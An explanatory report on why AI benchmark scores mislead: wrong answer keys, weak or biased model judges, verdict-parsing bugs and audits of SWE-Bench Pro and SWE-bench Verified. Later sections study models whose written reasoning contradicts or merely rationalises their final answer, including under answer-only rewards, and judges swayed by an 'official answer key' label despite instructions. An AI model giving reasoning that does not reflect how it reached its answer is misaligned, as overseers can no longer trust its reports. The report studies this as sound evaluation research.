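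| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

In the first three benchmarks, the physicists traced 148 of 152 cases to the grader or the benchmark. With HLE-Physics included, they traced 238 of 250, or 95%.

Some of the grader errors are obvious. One PRISM-Physics problem asks about a diver entering the water. The grader gave the model zero, although the reviewer judged its answers to all four parts identical to the key. They differed only in small points of notation, such as *bx*/*m* instead of (*b*/*m*)*x*.

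The benchmark errors also include simple slips. For an HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars, the answer key gives −√2, although the derivation behind it leads to 2 − √2. The answer can't be negative because the question asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative.

After the audit, the team removed the faulty questions from these four benchmarks and tested the models again with a model judge. On the other two, specialists repaired questions where they could. The scores are averages over several attempts per question:

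| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
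| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The errors also distorted comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol, but their scores were almost equal after the correction.

#### How far to trust the new scores

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after 86 of the 202 questions were removed. Removing questions that the model had failed is enough to explain the whole rise, because its original score corresponds to about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions. The new score is therefore fair only if the 86 removed questions really were faulty. The reviewers looked only at rejected responses, so they couldn't find questions where the model's answer matched a wrong key.

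The reviewers weren't entirely independent either, since they saw a preliminary review written by an AI. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on 140 of them (71%). Most of their disagreements were about whether the error was the grader's or the benchmark's. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault on only 22 of the 196 questions (11%). A third review settled all the disagreements. The finding that few of the rejections were the model's fault is therefore more reliable than the exact split between grader and benchmark errors.

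CMT-Benchmark provides cleaner evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and removed one. The same judge graded the responses before and after these changes, so the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% must come mainly from the corrected questions and answer keys. A repair could make a question easier by adding an assumption, although the team tried to add only what was needed for a single correct answer.

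The models also made real mistakes. On 45 questions across the six corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol failed at least three of four attempts. On one of these questions, it found the three correct numbers each time but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

### Why CritPt went from 32% to 83%

The physicists couldn't trace individual rejections on CritPt because its answer keys aren't public. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had reported only an overall score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on the 70 challenges. The physicists solved 56 of the challenges themselves, wrote their own keys and graded new responses against them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before they changed any questions.

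The smaller set of challenges explains at most about 8 points of this 50-point gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is equivalent to solving 22.6 of them. If all the successes had been among the 56 audited challenges, the score on those would have been 22.6/56, or 40.4%.

At least 42 points must come from other differences between the two evaluations, most likely the grader and the reference answers. The physicists also gave the model tools, which may have contributed if Artificial Analysis tested it without them. Repairing 19 of the questions and removing two raised the score by only another 5 points, to 87.5%.

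Without the official keys, nobody outside the benchmark can tell how many of the 42 points come from wrong keys and how many from a grader that rejected correct answers. The new keys may also contain mistakes. Only one specialist worked on each challenge, and they could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. If a specialist overlooked a model's mistake, GPT-5.6-Sol could gain a point by making the same one. But a few shared errors wouldn't explain such a large gap, and a separate audit supports the result. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic used a different model and judge, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

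### One benchmark, two judges

On Omni-MATH, researchers could see what happens when only the judge changes. The benchmark has 4,428 problems at the level of mathematical olympiads, and its developers trained a model called Omni-Judge to grade the answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, first had a mathematician clean the problems. The result, Omni-MATH-2, has 4,181 problems with an exact answer and another 247 that a simple comparison with a key can't grade properly, for instance because they ask for a proof. The team then graded the same responses to the 4,181 problems with Omni-Judge and with GPT-5 mini:

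| Tested model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.5 points and moved from third place to first, while Kimi K2 Thinking's score hardly changed.

Two mathematicians checked which judge was right in 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. After they excluded cases with a faulty question or answer key, 84 remained, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of them (96.4%). Most of these errors came from treating equivalent answers as different. In one case, the key was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

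The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate only where the two judges disagreed, which was on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 8%. Omni-Judge was therefore wrong on nearly 8% of all the answers, plus any that both judges misjudged.

Two judges can give a model nearly the same score while disagreeing on hundreds of its answers. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but GPT-5's score changed by only about one point, or 44 answers, because Omni-Judge's mistakes went in both directions. GPT-5 mini must have accepted about 191 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 147 that Omni-Judge accepted.

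### When the tested model is stronger than its judge

The two judges differed most on hard problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro lower than GPT-5 mini did, by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest. On the hardest quarter, it also scored GPT-5 and Kimi higher than GPT-5 mini did. A weak judge can therefore distort the ranking most on the problems meant to separate the best models.

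Strong models sometimes put a correct answer in a form that a weaker judge can't recognize. For one olympiad problem, the answer key gave a long sum, which GPT-5 had simplified to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the two formulas looked different. The mathematicians used several language models to help prove the formulas equal. Rule-based graders have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues found that they rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones.

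A judge doesn't have to be as good at mathematics as the model it grades, because comparing an answer with a key is usually easier than solving the problem. GPT-5 mini, though smaller than GPT-5, correctly accepted the simplified formula.

An automatic grader can still misjudge an answer if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 found infinitely many, including 9 and 2, for which 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini was told to treat the key as correct, so it rejected GPT-5's better answer. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

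Judges can also penalize a model for pointing out that a question is faulty. Among the problems outside the clean set, 61 had originally come with an image. For 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that information was missing, and the researchers confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 as incorrect, so a model that guessed the intended number would have scored higher.

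The judge's ability matters much more when it has no answer key. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without a key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

### What sways a model judge?

Many tested models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a judge may see it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess short answers to 500 factual questions without a key, once with the reasoning and once without it. The study reports errors as a share of all answers. Converted into shares of the wrong and the correct answers, the results for four pairs are:

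| Judge | Answers by | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

Qwen3-8B became much more lenient when it saw the reasoning, accepting 88% of the answers although only 23% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the weak model's reasoning to find mistakes, but became too strict and rejected almost half of the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled even the strong judges, probably because it was more convincing.

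The judges also reacted to the style of the reasoning. When the researchers added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, such as one about the Earth's orbit, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the same answers instead of 49%. All the judges had to give a verdict immediately, so judges that reason first may be harder to mislead. An answer key should also help, but when only the final answer counts, it is safer not to show the judge the reasoning.

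A label on an answer can have a similar effect. Dessai (2026), in *GradeTrap*, showed three models pictures of worksheets with 45 questions about practical trade-offs. The student's answer was the one that the model itself had preferred earlier, and a card next to it gave a different answer. The instructions told the model to solve the question independently and ignore everything else on the sheet, including any official answer key. Only the heading of the card changed:

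| Heading of the card | Models gave the card's answer |
|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 5.4% |
| Peer review | 7.2% |
| Teacher review | 12.3% |
| Official answer key | 24.9% |

The increase for peer review could be due to chance, but the other two increases are clear. With the official key, the share rose from 4% to 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 8% to 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 4% to 9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

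The questions have no single correct answer, so the experiment measures how often models switch answers, not how often they become wrong. The models were also answering the questions rather than grading. Still, the result suggests that a model asked to check an answer key may be more likely to agree because of the label alone. Telling the model to ignore the key isn't enough, so it is better to withhold the key until the model has answered.

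### Reading the judge's verdict

Even a correct verdict is useless if a program misreads it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small models give up a correct answer when a user objects. A model judge labelled each final answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run produced these counts:

| Verdict | Count |
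|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

The results also showed that the tested model, which is very small, had answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read conversations in which the model ended up with a wrong answer. The program that read the verdicts first searched for the letters CORRECT, which also appear in INCORRECT, so it counted every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers fixed it by matching whole words and looking for INCORRECT first.

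Text search had also caused errors in their grading. A rule counted a response as correct if it contained the correct answer anywhere. When a model gave in to the user and replied, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", the rule marked the response correct because it contained "Mars". Switching to the model judge changed 17% of the labels for one tested model and 21% for the other. The measured share of cases in which the models gave up a correct answer rose by about 18 and 24 percentage points. The researchers checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand but didn't compare all of them with human labels.

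Counting the verdicts takes a minute and catches errors as large as this one. A category with no cases, or a weak model with a perfect score, is a reason to check the data. But a program that misreads only one verdict in twenty would produce believable totals, so someone should also compare a few dozen of the judge's original replies with the recorded verdicts. It helps to save all the responses and replies. Because Aamir and Bin Adil had saved theirs, they could regrade everything within minutes without rerunning the tested models.

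## Why do reasoning and answer contradict each other?

A program that misreads verdicts can make a model judge seem to contradict itself, but some contradictions really are in the text. There are three kinds:

- A benchmark's rationale can conflict with its own answer key. For the HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars, the derivation leads to 2 − √2, but the key says −√2.
- A judge's explanation can conflict with its verdict. In an invented example, a judge has to say whether a program finds the largest number in a list. It answers "no" and then explains that the program compares all the numbers and returns the largest, as required.
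- A tested model's reasoning can support a different answer from the one it gives. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show a response in which the reasoning arrives at *X* = −11 but the final answer is 10.

If a question has only one correct answer and a model's reasoning contradicts its answer, at least one of the two must be wrong, so the contradiction is worth checking. But most errors occur without one.

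### When the rationale conflicts with the key

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam in two stages. They labelled each item's question, answer key and rationale separately as valid, invalid or uncertain.

In the first stage, outside experts assessed the question, key and rationale of each item, and several models tried repeatedly to answer the question. Internal experts then weighed the evidence and accepted an item unchanged only if both the question and the key were sound. They did not treat agreement among the models as proof that a key was right. A faulty rationale alone did not disqualify an item, because this benchmark's usual scoring does not use the rationale.

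The second stage was for items that experts could repair without changing what the question tests. Two teams independently proposed corrections, models generated more, and internal experts decided on the final version.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 |
| Revised and verified | 1,143 |
| Uncertain | 689 |
| Total | 2,500 |

Some of the 1,143 revised items had a fault only in the rationale, so not all of them count as benchmark errors. The uncertain items may be correct, but the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, or could not agree.

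The separate labels show where the problems were. These are the shares among the 1,832 items that did not pass the first stage, for four of the subjects:

| Subject | Question valid | Key valid | Rationale invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 58.6% | 66.4% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Physics | 30.0% | under 30% | 10.9% |

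Physics has few invalid rationales only because the reviewers marked 67% of them as uncertain.

In mathematics, 65.9% of these items had an invalid rationale but only 36.8% had an invalid key. So at least 29% had an invalid rationale even though the reviewers had not found the key wrong. Correcting a key to match its rationale could therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The reviewers sorted the faults into 19 types: five for questions, ten for rationales and four for keys. The faults in rationales include missing steps and garbled notation, so the percentages don't show how often a rationale led to a different answer from the key.

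A rationale can also agree with a wrong key, in which case comparing the two does not reveal the error. One question is about a method for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task is to find the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The rate is exactly 1, because the two probabilities that the method compares are identical. In the original rationale, small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations were said to push the rate below 1, and the key was wrong too.

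Correcting the benchmark raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the items with a corrected question or answer key, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The seven models in the main results kept their order, except that the correction broke a tie for fourth place.

Human experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so many of the conflicts between rationale and answer key may be ordinary mistakes, such as a term dropped in copying. This is a guess, because the 19 error types describe what is wrong with an item, not how it happened.

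### When a judge argues against its own verdict

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. In one version of the instructions, the model had to answer yes or no and then explain its verdict. In another, it also had to correct any program it rejected.

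GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported the verdict, without judging the program itself. It distinguished two kinds of contradiction. In "NO but positive" cases, the model rejects a program and then describes it as correct, and in "YES but negative" cases, the model accepts a program and then describes a fault in it.

| Model | Contradictions | NO but positive | YES but negative |
|---|---|---|---|
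| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a more even mix. Each model gave roughly 2,800 explanations, so the other four contradicted themselves in about 2 to 6% of cases. GPT-4o's low count may understate its contradictions, because it checked its own explanations. All five models are now old, and current ones may contradict themselves less often.

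When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected a program that it had defended in its explanation. When Gemini did, it usually accepted a program and then pointed out a fault, which a user who read only the verdict would miss.

### Most wrong verdicts come with matching reasons

GPT-4o gave at most 57 "NO but positive" explanations across all the benchmarks and both sets of instructions. It rejected 451 correct programs on one benchmark with one set of instructions alone, so nearly all of its wrong rejections came with an explanation that matched the verdict or was unclear.

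The models often invented a reason for rejecting a correct program. In 48% of all wrong rejections, the model broadly claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving a testable example. In another 14%, the model added a requirement not in the task.

A model can also give a wrong reason for a correct verdict. When GPT-4o rightly rejected faulty programs from the HumanEval benchmark, it described the symptom correctly in 98% of cases but the type of fault in only 59%. In one example, a program for counting digits stopped its loop at 12 instead of 0. GPT-4o attributed the failure to missing logic, although the only fault was a wrong value.

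*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether wrong verdicts come with matching reasons. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person decided which response was better, or that the two were equal, on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. Twelve model judges then made the same comparisons.

The researchers also asked annotators to work out which verdict each of 390 of the judges' rationales supported, without seeing the instruction or the responses. The rationales were in English, Norwegian and Urdu. When the judge was wrong, the annotators inferred the same wrong verdict from 87% of its rationales and the right one from only 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. The annotators were good at this task, recovering the verdict from 99% of 75 rationales written by people.

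A check for contradictions will therefore miss most wrong verdicts. If a judge got 100 verdicts wrong and its rationales followed the same pattern, 87 of the rationales would support the wrong verdict. The check would catch two of the errors, or at most 13 if it also flagged every unclear rationale.

In this study, "wrong" means that the judge disagreed with the human preference. Only one person labelled each pair, although someone else reviewed the work, so some of those "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable. A fluent rationale is less worrying when it supports a defensible preference than when it supports a false statement. But Jin and Chen found the same pattern with programs, whose correctness doesn't depend on taste.

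### When the reasoning supports another option

To find contradictions in a tested model's response, a checker has to read the reasoning without being influenced by the final answer. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, developed a simple method for this:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question in one of six languages and writes out its reasoning.
2. Another model translates the response into English if necessary.
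3. The researchers remove the final answer.
4. An evaluator reads the remaining reasoning and picks the option it supports, or marks it as inconclusive.

If the evaluator doesn't arrive at the tested model's answer, the response counts as a mismatch, even when the reasoning reaches no conclusion. For example, one model was asked what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. It reasoned in Korean, and at the end it suggested 40% or 55% and said it needed more data.

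*CLARity* (2025) distinguishes three types of mismatch. In the first, the model rules out every option in its reasoning but picks one anyway. In the second, it judges several options plausible but gives only some of them. In the third, which is a contradiction in the strict sense, it settles on one option in its reasoning and gives another as its answer.

Ovalle and colleagues applied their method to about 66,000 responses from six models, using Llama 4 Scout as the evaluator. They included one of the models, Qwen3-32B, both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before replying.

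| Language | Mismatches, range over all models | Qwen3-32B without thinking | Qwen3-32B with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% |

Thinking reduced mismatches in every language except Ukrainian, where the rate was nearly the same with and without it. Mismatches were more common in the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

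Even when the model's answer was right, the evaluator found mismatches in 6 to 9% of Korean responses, compared with less than 3% in the other languages. Such a large gap for all six models could mean that something went wrong in the Korean data or the translation. The researchers had a native speaker check 30 translations from Spanish, two of which contained errors, but they report no such check for Korean.

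A mismatch between reasoning and answer can be a useful warning that the answer is wrong, but most wrong answers don't have one. In Hindi, Qwen2.5-32B answered 70% of the questions correctly, and the evaluator found mismatches in 22.2% of its wrong answers and 1.6% of its right ones. In a set of 1,000 questions, that would be about 67 mismatches among 300 wrong answers and 11 among 700 right ones. About 85% of the mismatches would therefore mark a wrong answer, but the other 233 wrong answers would come with reasoning that appears to support them. In English, the method caught only 3 to 13% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

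#### How reliable is the evaluator?

The evidence that the evaluator reads the reasoning correctly is weak. It picked the same answer as human annotators on 15 of 24 items (62.5%), a small sample that excludes items on which the annotators disagreed.

Mismatch rates of 1 to 3% in English would be unlikely if the evaluator misread more than a third of all responses. The 24 items were probably harder than usual, or people may be quicker than the evaluator to call reasoning inconclusive, in which case the true rates could be higher than reported.

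One of the study's examples looks like an evaluator error. The question is where the population has grown fastest. The model's reasoning rejects option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, then supports option D, which describes Africa's growth as steady. The model answers D, but the evaluator labeled the reasoning as supporting A. The contradiction rates are therefore only rough estimates, and someone should read a sample of the flagged responses before drawing conclusions about a particular model.

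### Does training cause the mismatch?

The best-supported cause is training that rewards only the final answer. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it solve many problems and rewarding it whenever its answer matches the answer key. If the correct answer is 10, a response that derives −11 and then answers 10 gets the full reward, so the training doesn't discourage it.

Jia and colleagues tested the effect of this by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles text and images, on the same problems with different rewards. Some of the rewards also included another model's assessment of the reasoning. After training, a judge checked whether each copy's reasoning supported its final answer on 2,500 test questions.

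| Reward | Correct answers | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Final answer and a score for the reasoning | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Final answer and a ranking of the reasoning | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Rewarding only the final answer raised the model's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but almost none of the gain came from responses with consistent reasoning. When the reward also depended on the reasoning, inconsistency fell below its original level and accuracy was at least as high. A fourth method, which scored each step separately, did less well, with 49.1% correct answers and 2.3% correct but inconsistent ones.

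The copies differed only in the reward, so the experiment is good evidence that the reward caused the difference, at least for this model. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) provides further evidence. Rewarding only the answer made models more accurate but less consistent, and adding a reward for consistency reversed the decline.

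A model's earlier training also affects whether its reasoning supports its answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared small Llama and Qwen models trained with rewards for correct answers. The Llama models reached the highest possible reward sooner, but their reasoning often did not justify their answers, and they improved less on new problems. When a Llama model was first trained on written-out reasoning, its reasoning supported its answers better, and it improved more on new problems than when it was first trained on final solutions alone.

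All of these experiments used small open models. The same cause may explain contradictions in the leading commercial models, but this is conjecture because their developers don't publish enough about how they reward reasoning.

### Is the answer settled before the reasoning?

A model may have chosen an answer before it starts writing its reasoning. The reasoning would then be a justification after the fact and might not support the answer.

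In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open models. After each step of the written reasoning, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and compared this estimate with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The estimate and the text agreed on only 61.9% of the steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps hardly affected the accuracy of the final answers, so much of that text was probably unnecessary.

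But a model that settles on option B early and then gives good reasons for B is consistent, so a mismatch in timing alone is not a contradiction. The measurement also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model wrote any reasoning. When they altered that activity to favour a wrong answer, the model often changed its answer and wrote reasoning to go with it. Some of this reasoning used false premises. In other cases the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them, which is the kind of mismatch Ovalle and colleagues looked for. An answer fixed in advance can therefore cause a mismatch, but the researchers produced these cases artificially, and nobody has shown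 how many ordinary mismatches arise this way.

On some tasks, models do not settle on the answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen models by stopping them after the first step of school mathematics problems and asking for the answer. Of the problems they went on to solve, the models answered fewer than 5% correctly at that point. A model can rarely answer a multi-step arithmetic problem before working through it, but it may recognize the answer to a factual question immediately. Li and colleagues also found larger differences between benchmarks than between models.

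The same study of Qwen models found that a model reading a finished solution relies more on the stated answer than on the steps before it. This reliance could make models poor at noticing contradictions between the two, and it is a good reason to remove the final answer before a model reads the solution, as Ovalle and colleagues did.

### Should a judge give its reasons first?

Language models can't go back and change a word they have written, so when a judge has to start with "yes" or "no", its reasoning may come too late to correct a wrong verdict. This would explain the "NO but positive" cases, in which the model rejects a program and then describes nothing wrong with it. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Jin and Chen always asked for the verdict first.

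A model may also switch answers without stating the change, so that its reasoning supports one option and its final answer gives another. Li and colleagues classified 5.2% of their mismatches as possible silent corrections, in which the internal estimate and the text disagreed for a while and then matched again. This pattern is compatible with an unstated switch but doesn't prove one, so this explanation for contradictions remains conjecture.

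Putting the reasoning before the answer doesn't prevent all contradictions. The responses that Ovalle and colleagues studied used this order, and mismatches still occurred.

Asking a judge for a rationale before its verdict doesn't reliably make the verdict more accurate either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that rationales raised judges' average agreement with people by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale when the judges assessed all five criteria in one reply, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately. The gain came mainly from three weak judges, which often failed to give a readable verdict without a rationale and failed less often with one. Six of the other nine judges did worse with rationales.

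*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a model's scores agreed better with human ratings when the model gave the score before the explanation. The study needed only the scores, so it could drop the explanations and save most of the computation.

Asking a model to explain its verdict can change the verdict, even when the explanation comes afterwards. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it then had to explain its answer, and 73% when it also had to offer a correction. The explanation can't have influenced these verdicts, because the model had not written it yet. The instructions must have made GPT-4o stricter, perhaps because they suggested that there was a fault to find. With these instructions, it accepted none of the faulty programs, compared with 2.4%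 when it only had to answer yes or no. Other models reacted differently, and Gemini's rate of wrong rejections fell slightly when it had to explain its answers.

Many current models reason before they write the visible reply, so the order of verdict and explanation may matter less for them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten such models the answer key and had them judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Reducing their reasoning changed neither their accuracy nor the balance between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

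Detailed instructions made these judges stricter too. The share of their errors that were wrong acceptances fell by 28.9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. The study can't reveal errors that nearly all the judges made, because the labels for 553 of the 600 answers came from agreement among those judges.

In another test, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that more reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent when they compared the same responses in a different order. Evaluators who want explanations can therefore ask for them, but they should test the judge with the exact instructions they plan to use. Explanations help evaluators understand a disputed verdict, but someone has to check the answer itself to find out whether the verdict is correct.

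## How should people check a sample independently?

A person's check of a model's work is not independent if they read the model's reasoning first, have a stake in the result, or see only the items that a model picked out.

In a blind check, the reviewer doesn't see the model's label, verdict or reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, calls a clinician's check "measurement" when no machine grade is visible, and "endorsement" when the clinician sees the machine's rejection and its reasons. An endorsement is weaker evidence than a person reaching the same result alone, because it shows that the person found the model's reasons acceptable.

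### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used programming benchmark from the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a change and writes the code for it. Hidden tests, small programs that run the new code, then determine whether the solution passes.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the files several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

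| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI summarizes this as about 30% of the benchmark. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution can pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, while the agents found the problem in 4.1%.

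The engineers first judged each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution, and could read the filter's analysis only afterwards. This kept the analysis from influencing their first judgement, but seeing the reference solution may make an unstated requirement look more obvious than it is. If they knew that a filter had flagged every task they were given, that was also a hint that something might be wrong.

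OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because its own models compete on the benchmark. It published the audit on July 8, 2026, the same week it released its model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Nothing suggests that this influenced the engineers, and Scale AI, which had more reason to defend the benchmark, also found many faults. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how researchers from Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That number can't be compared with OpenAI's 30%, because the researchers changed only grading files in 223 of the tasks, for instance to run fewer irrelevant tests.

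### A random sample or a targeted one?

The weak point of OpenAI's audit is that nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks it missed. If 5% of those tasks are broken, the engineers' total rises by about 22, from 249 to 271 (37% of the benchmark). If 20% are broken, it rises by 89, to 338 (46%). Having more engineers review each task wouldn't help, because they would all be looking at the same 286 tasks.

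Such misses occurred in Scale AI's revision. Two audits led by language models flagged 200 tasks. A final review of the whole set then corrected the instructions or tests of 102 more tasks, most of which neither audit had flagged. Public reports can't replace such a review. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that another revised version of the benchmark started from 119 publicly reported problem tasks, less than half the number that OpenAI's engineers found.

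A targeted sample is good for finding faults to repair, but auditors need a random sample from the whole benchmark to estimate how many faults there are. They can use both, as long as they count the two samples separately.

#### SWE-bench Verified, checked twice

SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same type, shows how much the selection matters. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly drawn SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that the company's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then rated each task, and one severe rating was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

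*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. None of the three developers who checked this task in 2024 had rated the problem as severe.

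OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Because this sample wasn't random, the 59.4% of its tasks that were faulty can't be taken as the share for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be faulty. The true share is probably higher than that but well below 59.4%, because a model is more likely to fail a task when the tests reject correct solutions.

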